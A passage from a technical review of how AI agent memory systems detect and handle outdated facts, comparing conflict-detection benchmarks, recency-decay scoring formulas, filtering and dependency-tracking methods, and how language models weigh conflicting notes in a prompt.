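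In ordinary conversation the keys are harder to get right, because people use different words for the same attribute. Qin and Lu (2026), in *Memory of Memory*, used a language model to assign keys to a stream of facts about 239 attributes, and it produced 346 keys. If an agent files a runner's old time under "5K PB" and the new one under "personal best over 5 km", it will treat both as current. Qin and Lu's system looks for similar existing keys and uses a model to judge whether two of them name the same attribute. The system gives the model only the keys. When the input also included the values, the model merged 2 of 135 candidate pairs, compared with 37 of 133 without them.

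### Conflicts that nobody states

A conflict is explicit if the user says that the old fact is over. Chao and colleagues call it implicit if the new message rules out the old note only in combination with general knowledge, and nobody has openly corrected the note since. An implicit conflict can concern a single attribute, or it can be propagated, which means that a change in one attribute undermines a note about another:

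| Conflict | Old note | New message | What the agent has to infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Lives in Seattle | "I no longer live in Seattle" | Nothing |
| Implicit, same attribute | Lives in Seattle | Has a new lease in Portland and is setting up utilities | People usually live where they set up utilities |
| Propagated | Cycles to work every day | Broke a leg playing basketball yesterday | Nobody cycles with a broken leg |

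Labelling memories more precisely doesn't help with propagated conflicts, where a change in one fact makes a note about another untrue. Suppose an agent has a note that a user cycles to work, and the user then mentions a leg injury. The agent correctly stores the commute and the injury as different attributes, so a rule that replaces old notes with newer ones about the same attribute leaves the cycling note untouched. The agent should suspend that note instead of deleting it, because it becomes true again once the leg heals.

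Some of these inferences are uncertain. In another of Chao and colleagues' examples, a user who had got used to life in Portland later writes about finding a bark scorpion in a boot, after dry heat drove it indoors. In the benchmark, this means the user no longer lives in Portland, but someone on a long holiday could write the same message.

### How often models notice

STALE, a benchmark by Chao and colleagues, has 400 scenarios, half with a conflict on one attribute and half with a propagated conflict. Each scenario places the old and new messages in a conversation history of up to 150,000 tokens (words or parts of words), most of it about other things. The agent then answers three questions per scenario, 1,200 in total. The first asks directly whether the old fact still holds, for example whether the user still cycles to work. The second assumes it does and asks for a maintenance plan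 for the bike the user rides every day. The third is an ordinary request, such as a commute plan for this week, that the agent can only answer well by using the new fact.

These are the percentages of correct answers, with same-attribute conflicts before the slash and propagated ones after it:

| System | Direct question | Old fact taken for granted | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
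| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5 / 21 | 10 / 9 | 42.5 / 36.5 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem (with GPT-4o-mini) | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMem (with GPT-4o-mini) | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

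The score for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from the benchmark's code repository, icedreamc's *STALE and CUP-Mem*. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% of questions correctly overall. Every model in the table did worse on propagated conflicts than on same-attribute conflicts, and questions that assumed the old fact was still true were the hardest. When asked directly about same-attribute conflicts, Gemini recognised the change in 92% of cases, but in most of the same scenarios it accepted the outdated fact when a question assumed it.

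Of the five existing memory systems in the study, only LightMem did better than GPT-4o-mini without a memory system, but even LightMem seldom revised its notes. When a new message arrived, the old note was among the three closest matches in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of those old notes for an update. Its memory then contained both the outdated and current notes, and the reader model had to choose between them later.

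A newer model did not solve the problem by itself. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 on all 400 scenarios, giving it passages selected from the history, and it answered 39.5% correctly. The selected passages included both the old and the new statement only about 58% of the time, so part of this failure comes from the search. A message about a new lease, for example, shares hardly any words with a question about weekend plans, so the search can miss it.

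### Revising notes when the news arrives

CUPMem, Chao and colleagues' prototype, checks for conflicts when it writes to memory instead of when the user asks something. It sorts notes into a fixed scheme of domains, such as health or daily routine, each with several slots. If the user reports the broken leg, CUPMem extracts the change, files it under health, and uses a language model to identify other parts of the scheme that the change could affect. It collects the notes stored there, adds some close matches from the rest of the memory, and has the model judge each one. The model can keep a note, mark it as stale, replace it, or mark the current value as unknown. The cycling note might become stale with no known replacement, because the user hasn't said how they will get to work.

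CUPMem answers questions using only notes that are still active, and it rejects premises that it has already marked as outdated. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from direct questions and from questions that assume the old fact is still true. On ordinary requests, GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem still failed more than half the time.

*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a stronger model, Qwen3.5-122B, did better with CUPMem, scoring 80.6% on 60 propagated conflicts, while the simplest alternative scored 33.3%. But CUPMem used about two million tokens per scenario, nine times as many as the simple methods, because it examines every session whether or not anyone later asks about it.

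Xiong and colleagues' method, TRACE, runs only when an agent returns to a project that others have continued. It scans the events during the absence for any that might undermine a stored item, then checks each suspect pair of event and item more carefully. On the same 60 conflicts, it scored 58.9% with a quarter of CUPMem's tokens. In their main test on propagated conflicts, TRACE raised Gemini 3 Flash from 70.3% to 88.8% and Qwen from 28.3% to 52.3%, so switching models made a bigger difference than adding TRACE. These scores are not comparable with those in the table, because Xiong and colleagues rebuilt the scenarios around an agent's absence.

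An agent can also look for conflicts after drafting an answer. Sun and He found that checking each statement in the draft against memory misses assumptions the draft never states. For example, a list of weekend ideas can depend on the user living in Seattle without saying so. When GPT-5.5 checked drafts this way on ordinary requests, it found the outdated assumption in only 38% of cases. Sun and He's system therefore also lists the attributes that have changed and checks whether the draft fits the current value of each. With this check and a rewrite where necessary, Sonnet 5's score rose from 39.5% to 73.6%.

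A system tuned to catch more changes also cancels more valid notes. An earlier version of Sun and He's system caught 97.5% of real changes in a separate test but also flagged between 5% and 58% of valid facts as outdated, depending on the kind of case. The final version caught 87.5% and kept false alarms to 5% or less. It still altered 80% of answers where no facts had changed, mostly by adding a question for the user. A variant without those questions altered only 3% of such answers and scored 72.3% on STALE, so the questions added little accuracy. On a harder set of 120 scenarios, the system brought no significant gain.

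None of these tests included the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

### Changes that spread to other facts

The agent has to supply the connection between leg and bicycle from general knowledge. In *MEME* (Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026), the user states the connection outright, and memory systems still fail. A user might say that they will switch to a certain medication if they develop high blood pressure, and later report high blood pressure. The agent should then name the new medication, even though the user never said they had switched. Jung and colleagues call this task Cascade. In a second task, Absence, the user says that one fact depends on another but gives no rule for working out its new value. When the other fact changes, the agent should answer that the dependent fact is now uncertain.

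Jung and colleagues tested six memory systems on 100 simulated histories and gave credit only if a system also knew the original value before the change. The systems ranged from plain keyword search to agents that maintain their own files, and all ran on the small model gpt-4.1-mini. On average, the systems solved 2.9% of the Cascade questions and 1.4% of the Absence questions. The tasks are solvable, since Claude Opus 4.7 scored 91% across the benchmark's six tasks when it received only the relevant facts.

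Most systems had stored both the rule and the change. In one history that Jung and colleagues traced, four systems failed to retrieve the change, and the other two retrieved it but still gave the old value. Neither retrieving more notes nor using a stronger model for the final answer helped with Cascade, but spelling out the steps helped the two systems that had retrieved the change. The system based on similarity search solved 34% of the Cascade questions when told to find the rule, check whether its condition had changed and only then answer. The same instruction lowered its accuracy at repeating stored facts verbatim from 95% to 55%.

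The simplest file-based agent, which keeps everything in a single text file, did much better without such help when Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the notes. On a subset of 20 histories, it solved 32% of the Cascade questions and 59% of the Absence questions. Opus recorded each value with the fact it depended on. When that fact changed, Opus searched the file for dependent entries and updated them immediately, so the reader model found the new value there. Opus did not help two other systems, Mem0 and Graphiti, because they break conversations into short separate facts and lose the conditions linking them.

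The Opus version cost $4.54 per history, about 70 times as much as the same agent with gpt-4.1-mini. It processed only 2.2 times as many tokens, and the rest of the difference was the price per token, so an equally capable but cheaper model would make the method affordable. Accuracy also fell from 95% to 60% on word-for-word recall and from 70% to 20% on listing all of a fact's earlier values, which suggests that the agent lost old material as it edited the file.

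Invalidated notes are harder to identify when more steps separate them from the change. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) scores how accurately a system identifies the notes that a change invalidates, on a scale up to 100 that penalises both misses and false alarms. CUPMem scored 75.8 for notes one step from the change, 62.9 at two steps and 49.1 at three or more. Adding a procedure for following consequences raised its overall score from 64.3 to 71.5. An event can cancel notes of any age, and a search that discounts notes by age scored only 16.1, against 13.1 for a search without discounting.

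### Following recorded dependencies

If an agent has recorded which notes depend on which, it can follow the links mechanically. Truth maintenance systems, a type of AI program from the 1970s, stored the justification for each conclusion and withdrew the conclusion when the justification failed. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, apply this idea to notes in ordinary language and give every note one of four states:

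| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Active | The agent can rely on the note |
| Needs verification | Something that supported the note has changed |
| Historical only | The note records something from the past, such as a decision based on a claim that is now in doubt |
| Superseded | New evidence has replaced the note's content |

Suppose an agent notes that a hotel has free rooms on 10 January, bases a recommendation on that note, and uses the recommendation in a travel plan. It then learns that the hotel is full. A language model compares this news with the stored notes and marks the one about free rooms as superseded. The program then follows the links from that note without further judgement, marking the recommendation as needing verification and the travel plan as historical only. A note about a similar hotel stays active because no link leads to it, whereas a system that retired everything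 resembling the outdated note might retire this one too.

PACMI made 3 errors on 300 questions, compared with 29 for the best alternative. Most of this advantage came from a separate check for outdated premises in the question. Without the spread along links, PACMI made 11 errors, but the difference of eight could be due to chance (p = 0.057). The spread was almost unnecessary in this test because each case had only six old notes and the reader model nearly always saw the new evidence as well. Wang and colleagues tested another system that rewrites outdated notes in place. It answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly, while PACMI answered all of them correctly because it changes a note's state and leaves the text alone.

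The main limitation is that the benchmark supplies the links. Wang and colleagues did not test whether an agent could find them in raw text, or what happens if some are wrong. An agent that fills in a "derived from" field already has some of these links and can flag a summary as soon as one of its sources no longer holds. But that field would not connect the broken leg with the bicycle, because the agent derived neither note from the other. For such pairs, the agent has to guess which facts might be affected, as CUPMem does, or write the condition into the note, as Opus did in Jung and colleagues' test.

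### Conflicts that are not updates

In the examples so far, the newer information has been correct. *MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds two cases in which the agent should not replace the old note. The later statement may be false, or both statements may be true under different conditions. *EMIR²* (2026) reports results for six memory systems on this benchmark. LangMem was the best at real updates, with 50% correct, but it got only 19% when the later statement was false and 16% when the right answer depended on conditions. Letta got 40%, 22% and 84%, in the same order. A system that readily replaces old values can therefore do badly when it should keep them.

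The change rate helps an agent tell an update from a false statement. Suppose that 2% of statements about employers are wrong, that people change jobs an average of 0.2 times a year, and that the old note was right when written. If a new statement contradicts a note from 18 months ago, the odds are about 17 to 1 that the person has changed jobs. If it contradicts a note from yesterday, the odds are about 37 to 1 that the new statement is wrong.

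Sometimes the agent has no basis for choosing between conflicting values. Qin and Lu give the example of two messages that name different rooms for a meeting, with no sign of which one takes precedence. A "newest wins" rule would pick whichever message the system happened to process last. Their system marks the value as contested and keeps the alternative until a later message resolves the conflict.

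It also records which old value each new value replaced, so when a user retracts a mistaken update it can restore the original, which Graphiti could not do. In Qin and Lu's tests it recovered from every such error, while a memory that overwrites old values recovered from none. These records also let it drop an outdated passage whenever it retrieves the newer one, which cut outdated answers to questions about changed facts from 19.4% to 10.9%. But it treats the value that arrived last as the newest, so rereading an old document could still make it take an outdated value as current.

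Keeping both values matters most when the agent is about to act. *StateFuse* (2026) compared memories that show unresolved conflicts with one that keeps only the latest entry. All of them reached 97.5% accuracy on 282 questions about conflicting facts. In a second test, agents could verify a fact before acting on it. Those that saw the conflicts always succeeded in the end. The agent with only the latest entry succeeded in 60% of cases and confidently did the wrong thing in the other 40%, because its memory contained no sign that it should check.

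A preference that depends on context can look like a fact that keeps changing. If a user likes cheap restaurants when alone and quiet, expensive ones with clients, the agent's notes will alternate between the two. An agent that treats these notes as updates will always recommend whatever suited the last occasion, and if it uses them to estimate how often the user's taste changes, it will conclude that the taste is very unstable. It should instead store two preferences, each with its condition, and new evidence for one should not reduce the weight of the other.

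*When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects 541 cases in which the request leaves out information the agent needs to choose an answer. Some involve preferences that depend on context. In others, a habit keeps starting and stopping, or two sources disagree, such as a written insurance policy and a verbal promise of an exception. Fixed rules always commit to one answer in these cases, even though the evidence doesn't support one. Taking the newest note treats the current phase of an on-and-off habit as permanent. Counting the notes on each side does no better for preferences that depend on context, because the two sides were tied in 28% of those cases and differed by at most one note in 71.5%.

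Many memory systems discard the conflict before the reader model receives it. Letta preserved it completely in 91.7% of the cases, Mem0 in 69.1%, and A-mem and MemOS in fewer than half. When Yang and colleagues gave five models the complete notes, the models usually described the conflict correctly but then gave overconfident recommendations or failed to ask the question that would have settled it. They did worst on the on-and-off habits, describing the history accurately but then giving advice as if the current phase would last.

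Yang and colleagues had some of the models choose an action before answering. The models could commit to one value, give a separate answer for each condition, ask the user, verify a source, postpone the decision, or suggest an easily reversed trial. The instructions told them to be more careful when a mistake would do more harm. This made the confidence of the answers fit the evidence better in all three models tested, but Gemini 3.1 Pro then covered less of the information relevant to the decision and improved little overall.

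## Ranking notes by age at retrieval

If an agent has not recognised that a new note replaces an old one, both stay active and every search considers both. Most memory systems rank notes by their similarity to the request. An embedding model turns the request and each note into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the search returns the notes whose numbers are closest to those of the request. The numbers depend only on the text, so a note's score for a given request doesn't change as the note ages. In a small test described in Mem0's *Agent Memory Staleness*, an outdated note about a user's breakfast scored 0.3144 and the current one 0.3136. The small difference comes from the notes' wording, not their age.

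### Adding recency to similarity

Many systems add a term for recency to the similarity score. The best-known formula comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), in which characters controlled by a language model live in a simulated village. Each character keeps a long list of observations and scores all of them before it acts:

$$\text{score} = \text{recency} + \text{importance} + \text{relevance}$$

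Recency is 0.995 to the power of the number of game hours since the character last retrieved the note. Importance is a rating from 1 (brushing teeth) to 10 (a break-up), which the language model assigns when it creates the note. Relevance is the note's similarity to the current situation. The system rescales each component to between 0 and 1 and weights all three equally. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme.

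A decay of 0.995 per hour gives a half-life of 138 hours, or just under six days. A simplified version with only similarity and recency, and without the rescaling, shows what this does to an assistant's notes:

| Request | Note | Similarity | Recency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home address | Old address, last retrieved 60 days ago | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Home address | New address, written yesterday | 0.85 | 0.89 | 1.74 |
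| Drug allergies | Penicillin allergy, last retrieved two years ago | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Drug allergies | Lunch order, written yesterday | 0.30 | 0.89 | 1.19 |
| Home address | Old address, if the agent retrieved it yesterday | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.79 |

Ranking notes by age correctly puts the new address above the old one. But it also puts yesterday's lunch order above the allergy, and the old address returns to first place if the agent retrieved it yesterday.

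A high importance rating could make up for the allergy note's age. The rating can't help with the addresses, because it never changes once the model assigns it. The rescaling also causes a problem after a pause. Exponential decay shrinks all recency scores by the same factor during the pause, and the rescaling cancels that factor out, so after a year without use, the most recently used note still gets a full recency score of 1.

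Giving recency less weight fixes the lunch order. If similarity gets a weight between 0.60 and 0.94 and recency gets the rest, the allergy and the new address both come first. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) uses 0.7 for similarity by default, with a half-life of 14 days. However, the range that works depends on the competing notes. With the paper's settings, yesterday's note about the discovery of penicillin, at a similarity of 0.75, would still outrank the allergy note.

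Some systems multiply similarity by recency instead of adding them. *Time-Decayed Vector Search in the Rhythm of TANGO* (2026) describes multiplication as a tighter coupling and addition as a soft preference. With the decay from the table, multiplying would reduce the two-year-old allergy note's score to almost zero. Mem0, a commercial memory service, limits this effect by keeping the multiplier between 0.3 for idle notes and 1.5 for recently used ones. A recently used note can still outrank an idle one that is almost five times as similar to the request.

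Mem0 tested this feature on a store of eight notes. After repeated warm-up searches, the current note ranked first for all three questions about changing facts, but for only one with the feature off. In the same test, a note about a penicillin allergy fell from first place to below fifth, and an article about the discovery of penicillin took its place because the warm-up searches had retrieved it. An assistant that passed only the top five notes to its reader model would have left out the allergy. Mem0 therefore advises leaving the feature off for allergies, legal commitments and other lasting facts.

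### Last use and last evidence

The old address ranks first in the last row of the table because retrieving a note resets the age used to score it. Each retrieval therefore raises the note's score in the next search, and this can repeat indefinitely. Even if every search returns both addresses, their ages reset together, so their recency scores are equal and the old address ranks first on similarity.

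The agent should measure a note's age from the last evidence for the fact, such as a new message that mentions the user's address, rather than from the last time it retrieved the note. Retrieving the note doesn't confirm that the user still lives there.

Many systems measure a note's age from its last retrieval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* teaches this rule and points out that frequently used notes stay fresh whatever their creation date. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) notes that MemoryBank, an early system with a forgetting curve, also restarts a note's decay at each access. In *MemX* (2026), decay has a 30-day half-life and restarts when a search returns a note but not when somebody merely views it, so browsing the store doesn't promote notes.

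*SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (2026) lengthens a note's half-life with use. In its 30-day simulation, the half-life was 1.2 hours for notes accessed once and 7.8 hours for notes accessed daily. An outdated address would therefore decay most slowly if the agent relied on it every day.

Mem0 defends using retrieval history by arguing that it predicts usefulness better than calendar age. That is reasonable for guessing what a user will need next. A programmer's current project should rank above one from last year, even if every note about the old project is still true. An agent can store the date a note was last retrieved to predict which topics will come up, and the date of the last evidence for it to estimate whether it is still true.

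Karhade's system for knowledge graphs treats a new observation with the same value as confirmation and resets the fact's age. A new observation with a clearly different value ends the old fact's lifetime. Rereading an old statement should not reset the age. In the rereading test in *When Old Facts Return*, the memory received outdated statements a second time, and sorting by the latest mention gave only 6.9% correct answers.

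### The change rates behind the constants

If recency is supposed to measure the probability that a note is still true, every half-life implies a change rate, which is 0.69 divided by the half-life:

| Source of the half-life | Half-life | Age measured from | Implied changes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SuperLocalMemory V3.3*, notes accessed once | 1.2 hours | Last access | About 5,000 |
| *Generative Agents* | 5.8 days | Last retrieval | 44 |
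| *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* | 14 days | Date of the document | 18 |
| *MemX* | 30 days | Last retrieval | 8.4 |
| Employer, at 0.2 changes a year | 3.5 years | Last evidence | 0.2 |

The agent program OpenClaw also uses 30 days, according to *Time-Decayed Vector Search in the Rhythm of TANGO*. These constants may suit news or a day's events in a village, but they are far too short for facts about people.

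Correcting the rate can make an outdated address rank above the current one. If people move house once every ten years on average, a 60-day-old address is still right with a probability of 0.98, and multiplying that by its similarity gives a score of 0.89. The new address scores only 0.85. In the first example, the new address ranked higher only because the short half-life made any 60-day-old fact count as almost certainly false. The allergy ranked too low for the same reason.

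No decay rate based on age alone can handle both cases. The old address is doubtful because the agent has since received a different one, and a formula that scores each note separately can't account for that. Decay can represent the chance that a fact changed without the agent hearing about it, but for an address that chance is small after two months.

### Separate rates for different notes

Giving lasting facts a slower decay at least protects the allergy. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Remember*, label every note as stable or temporary and give it the freshness

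$$e^{-\gamma \Delta t\,(1 + \ln(1 + \Delta t/10))}$$

where Δt is the note's age in conversation steps and γ is 0.002 for stable notes and 0.15 for temporary ones. The half-lives are about 102 steps and 3.5 steps. Because the clock counts steps instead of days, a talkative user's lasting facts fade faster than a quiet user's. The logarithm also makes the decay rate rise with age, although jobs and most of the facts Karhade studied become less likely to change the longer they have lasted.

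When no language model is available to assign the labels, the system assigns them by keyword, and words such as "tomorrow" or "will" mark a note as temporary. The note "Penicillin will put me in hospital" would therefore get the half-life of 3.5 steps.

Kang and colleagues tested rules for choosing which notes to keep when space is tight. They scored each rule from 0 to 1, penalising it for keeping useless notes and losing needed ones. On the conversation benchmark LoCoMo, with room for 128 tokens, a formula with the two decay rates scored 0.087. Scoring in the style of *Generative Agents* reached 0.026 at best, and keeping the newest notes reached 0.022. A small neural network, trained on which notes had answered earlier questions, scored 0.263. The formula also compares each note's words and names with the question. Kang and colleagues did not test the separate decay rates alone, so how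 much the rates contributed to the formula's score is unknown.

Comparisons of decay rates give better evidence for using separate rates. In *Chronofy* (2026), the best value of the decay parameter ranged from 0 for stable diagnoses to 10 for political events. In a study that used synthetic graphs, Wikipedia and simulated patient records, Karhade reports that a single decay rate for all facts did 18 times worse than no time weighting. He gives the example of a cancer patient with a genetic mutation recorded in 2021, which is still true, and a scan result from 2023, which no longer holds. A uniform decay rate penalises the mutation more because its record is older.

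*CAMeR* (Lai, 2026) tried to learn a separate decay rate for each note. The basic system multiplies every note's weight by 0.99 in each round of conversation and adds 0.2 when the note matches the request closely enough. A network with 81 parameters then predicted a rate to replace the fixed 0.99. In a test with 14 notes and 20 rounds, the notes' average weight fell to 0.23, compared with 0.94 at the fixed rate, because the network had learned to make the weights decay too fast.

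Lai attributes this to the small amount of training data, roughly 280 examples. The network's inputs may be a bigger obstacle. They included a note's current weight and how often and how recently the agent had used it, but nothing about its content or how long similar facts had lasted. The network therefore could not have distinguished an allergy from a lunch order that the agent had used equally often.

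The main benchmark, with 76 synthetic notes and 100 rounds, also measures only use. None of its facts change, so a good score means that frequently used notes keep more weight than unused ones. Karhade's rates are also learned, but from how long new values took to replace old ones, which is what an agent needs to know to judge staleness.

### Lowering the weight of contradicted notes

Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FadeMem*, combine decay with a response to new information. Notes start with a half-life of 11.25 days in a long-term layer or 5.02 days in a short-term layer, and a note's importance lengthens both. When a new note arrives, a language model compares it with similar ones. If it finds a contradiction, the system multiplies the old note's strength by

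$$e^{-\rho \times \min(1,\ \text{age difference}/W)}$$

where ρ sets the strength of the suppression and W is a window in days. With ρ = 2 and W = 30, for example, a new address would cut the strength of a 60-day-old one to 14%. It would leave an address from the day before at 94%.

Suppressing a recent note only weakly makes some sense, because facts such as employers and addresses rarely change within a day. But the formula uses only the difference in age, so it treats a mistaken new statement the same as a correction. If the user corrects a wrong address the next day, the wrong one keeps nearly all its strength. Each retrieval also strengthens a note, so this system still has the problem with last use.

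Wei and colleagues tested FadeMem on a synthetic set of 30-day interactions with 4,075 inserted conflicts. FadeMem chose the right way to handle 66.2% of the contradictions, compared with 62.3% for Mem0 and 58.7% for another system, MemGPT. On LoCoMo, removing all conflict handling lowered FadeMem's score on questions that combine several facts from 29.4 to 22.9. Neither result isolates the effect of the suppression formula, because the conflict handling also merges overlapping notes.

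### Learning from what happens after a note is used

If an agent can tell whether its tasks succeed, it can notice a bad note even when no other note contradicts it. Simsek (2026), in *When to Forget*, keeps two counts for each note and calculates

$$\text{Memory Worth} = \frac{\text{successes after retrieval}}{\text{successes after retrieval} + \text{failures after retrieval}}$$

In Simsek's scripted test with 20 text notes, one note contained facts about Czechoslovakia from before the country split in 1993. It suited the questions in the first 100 episodes, and its score reached 0.97. The questions then changed so that the note was wrong, and its score fell to about 0.40 by episode 500 and 0.17 by episode 3,000. By then, the three other tracked notes had scores between 0.73 and 0.77.

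The score measures which notes accompany success, not which ones cause it. In the same test, a general note on Python lists scored 0.77, the same as the specific note that solved the list tasks, because the search usually retrieved both. In a separate simulation, the most useful notes were retrieved only in hard tasks, where the agent often failed anyway. This lowered their scores so much that Memory Worth correlated negatively (−0.33) with the notes' real usefulness. *Causal Memory Policy* proposes to solve such problems by deliberately changing what the agent retrieves and measuring the effect.

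The method also needs many episodes to produce reliable scores. In a simulation with 100 notes of known usefulness, retrieved at random, the scores' correlation with usefulness reached 0.89 after 10,000 episodes. An assistant that handles ten tasks a day would need almost three years to reach that number. A note about an allergy may be retrieved only once in that time, and its score would be hardly any evidence of whether the note is true.

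Simsek's counts weight old and new retrievals equally, so the score responds slowly to change. If 97 of a note's first 100 retrievals led to success and every later one fails, it takes 143 failures for the score to drop below 0.4, his threshold for a low-value note. If both counts shrank by 5% at each retrieval, 18 failures would be enough. Simsek suggests this kind of discounting but did not test it.

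*MEMOIR* also credits notes after they have been used, and by default it estimates a note's contribution from the words it shares with the answer. When the reader model repeats a stale address from a note, that note shares words with the answer even though the answer is wrong. Notes that the search already favours get more chances to earn credit, so the system adds a bonus for notes it has rarely tried.

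### Discounting an evaluation but keeping the episode

An agent can discount its records of events and its judgements of those records at different rates. In *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026), the agent stores complete records of its earlier task attempts and never discounts them by age. Before a new task, it either reads similar records directly or first turns them into one of three kinds of temporary advice. It chooses based on how well each option worked in up to ten similar past tasks. It multiplies the weight of these evaluations by 0.998 at each step, which halves the weight about every 346 steps.

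An evaluation depends on what the memory contained at the time. A kind of advice that failed when drawn from five records might succeed when drawn from 500, so an old failure gradually becomes less informative. The record is still an accurate account of what the agent did.

Wang and colleagues compared four discount factors on household tasks in text form (ALFWorld) and a simulated online shop (WebShop):

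| Discount factor per step | Half-life (steps) | Success on ALFWorld | Success on WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | None | 88.7% | 48.7% |
| 0.998 | 346 | 96.0% | 54.0% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 87.3% | 44.7% |
| 0.98 | 34 | 90.0% | 48.7% |

The mild discount did best on both, but success did not fall steadily as the discount got stronger. At 0.998, an evaluation 100 steps older than another still has 82% of the newer one's weight. Such a small change seems unlikely to have raised success by five to seven points, and with only three runs per setting, part of the gain could be chance.

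The same separation would suit Simsek's scores. An agent could quickly discount old successes and failures without changing the note's text or the date of its last evidence.

### When to filter instead

If an agent knows that a fact has ended, it should leave the note out of the ranking altogether. *When Old Facts Return* compared this with several ways of preferring recent notes, using 130 software settings that had changed once:

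| Method | Correct answers | Answers with the outdated value |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 61.5% | 36.1% |
| Similar notes sorted by date | 50.8% | 0.8% |
| Language model told to prefer recent notes | 59.2% | 41.5% |
| Tracking which value is valid | 98.5% | 0% |

Sorting by date almost eliminated outdated answers, but the reader model attempted only 72 of the 130 questions. The newest notes were often about other settings and displaced the relevant one. The changes came from real software fixes, but a language model selected them and wrote them as short statements, which makes replacements easier to track than in conversation. The author's company sells memory software. In *MEMOIR*, retiring contradicted facts prevented 82.9% of stale retrievals, and the system can restore facts retired by mistake.

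The filter has to run before the search cuts its results down to a short list. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* found that the newest relevant document was often missing from the most similar candidates, so reordering those candidates couldn't recover it. For this reason, Mem0 reorders at least 50 candidates, even if the agent asks for only five.

A filter also works better than decay for questions about the past. If a user asks which address a parcel went to in March, decay ranks the current address higher, while a filter can select the one that was valid in March.

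Decay remains useful for notes with no known end date or replacement. The agent can multiply each note's similarity score by the probability that the note is still true, estimated from the change rate for that type of fact and the time since the last evidence for it. (The same rates set the expiry timers that trigger checks.) If the agent only suspects that a fact has changed, it can lower this probability instead of removing the note.

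In the example, the filter removes the old address no matter how recently the agent retrieved it, and the new address comes first with 0.85. The allergy note hardly decays and keeps its 0.90, and the lunch order scores at most 0.30.

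## How language models weigh old and new notes in a prompt

A filter can only remove notes that the agent has identified as outdated. If the agent has missed a change, or keeps older versions on purpose, the reader model receives old and new notes together and has to weigh them. If reader models did this reliably, an agent could leave the whole problem to them.

### Lists of measurements

Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025) tested this with numbers in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*. They showed models a sequence of 100 observations and, before each one, recorded the probability the model assigned to each possible next value. One task used rolls of a loaded die, and the other used numbers scattered around a mean with a variance of 1. At the 51st observation, the die began to favour a different face in the first task, and the mean fell from 2 to −2 in the second.

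Zhang and colleagues compared the models' predictions with those of a filter that raises its probability distribution to the power γ, the discount factor, before each update. When γ is 1, all observations keep equal weight. With a lower γ, older observations count for less, and in the second task the filter becomes an exponential average with a steady gain of 1 − γ. For each model, they looked for the γ that brought the filter's predictions closest to the model's.

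The best-fitting discount factor γ was below 1 for all the tested versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B. Versions trained to follow instructions discounted old observations more than the base versions did. But this result shows only that the models adapted after the change. At the end of the second task, a model that weighted all 100 observations equally would estimate a mean of about 0, while one that detected the jump and discarded the earlier observations would estimate about −2. The fit would also give the second model a γ below 1, even if it had weighted all observations equally before the jump.

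Zhang and colleagues don't report results for a sequence without a change, which would distinguish a model that always discounts old values from one that resets after an unexpected value. This matters because constant discounting makes estimates of stable quantities worse. The researchers also found that each model family had a characteristic discount factor across both tasks. If models apply the same rate to every list of numbers, it will be wrong for most lists, since the best rate depends on how fast a quantity drifts compared with the noise. The experiment can't show whether they do, because both tasks changed only once and at the same point. For numerical notes, an agent can avoid the problem by calculating the running estimate in code and putting only the result in the prompt.

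The paper is also inconsistent about whether the cause is attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier piece of text influences a language model's next prediction. In their introduction, Zhang and colleagues write that the quality of a model's inference is "decoupled" from the size of its attention scores. Later they report a correlation of −0.85 between attention to past observations and the model's distance from the filter, and call attention a "primary modulator". Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) had found in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* that the size of attention scores made a negligible difference in a similar task with biased coins.

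The three model families are small and date from 2023 and 2024. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) provides some evidence from a newer model. The researchers asked nine models to estimate magnitudes such as lengths and distances, with earlier trials still in the prompt. In one of their examples, a Kalman filter described GPT-5 Mini's answers better than the simpler statistical models they tried. None of the information in these tasks went out of date, though, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-5 Mini would discount an old note correctly.

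### An outdated statement next to the current one

Most notes are sentences, and the usual test for conflicts between them is FactConsolidation, a task in the benchmark MemoryAgentBench. The model receives a numbered list of statements, some of which contradict earlier ones, and is told that a higher number means a newer fact. For example, the list might first name Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and later name Thomas Kyd, in which case the correct answer is Kyd. Single-hop questions ask for one fact, and multi-hop questions require the model to combine several.

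Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, used the shortest version of the list, with 455 statements and 100 single-hop questions. For 74 of the questions, the list contained both an outdated and a current statement. Their search always found the current one, but Qwen2.5-7B answered 45% of all questions correctly when the prompt had room for about four statements. With room for about 34, accuracy fell to 32%.

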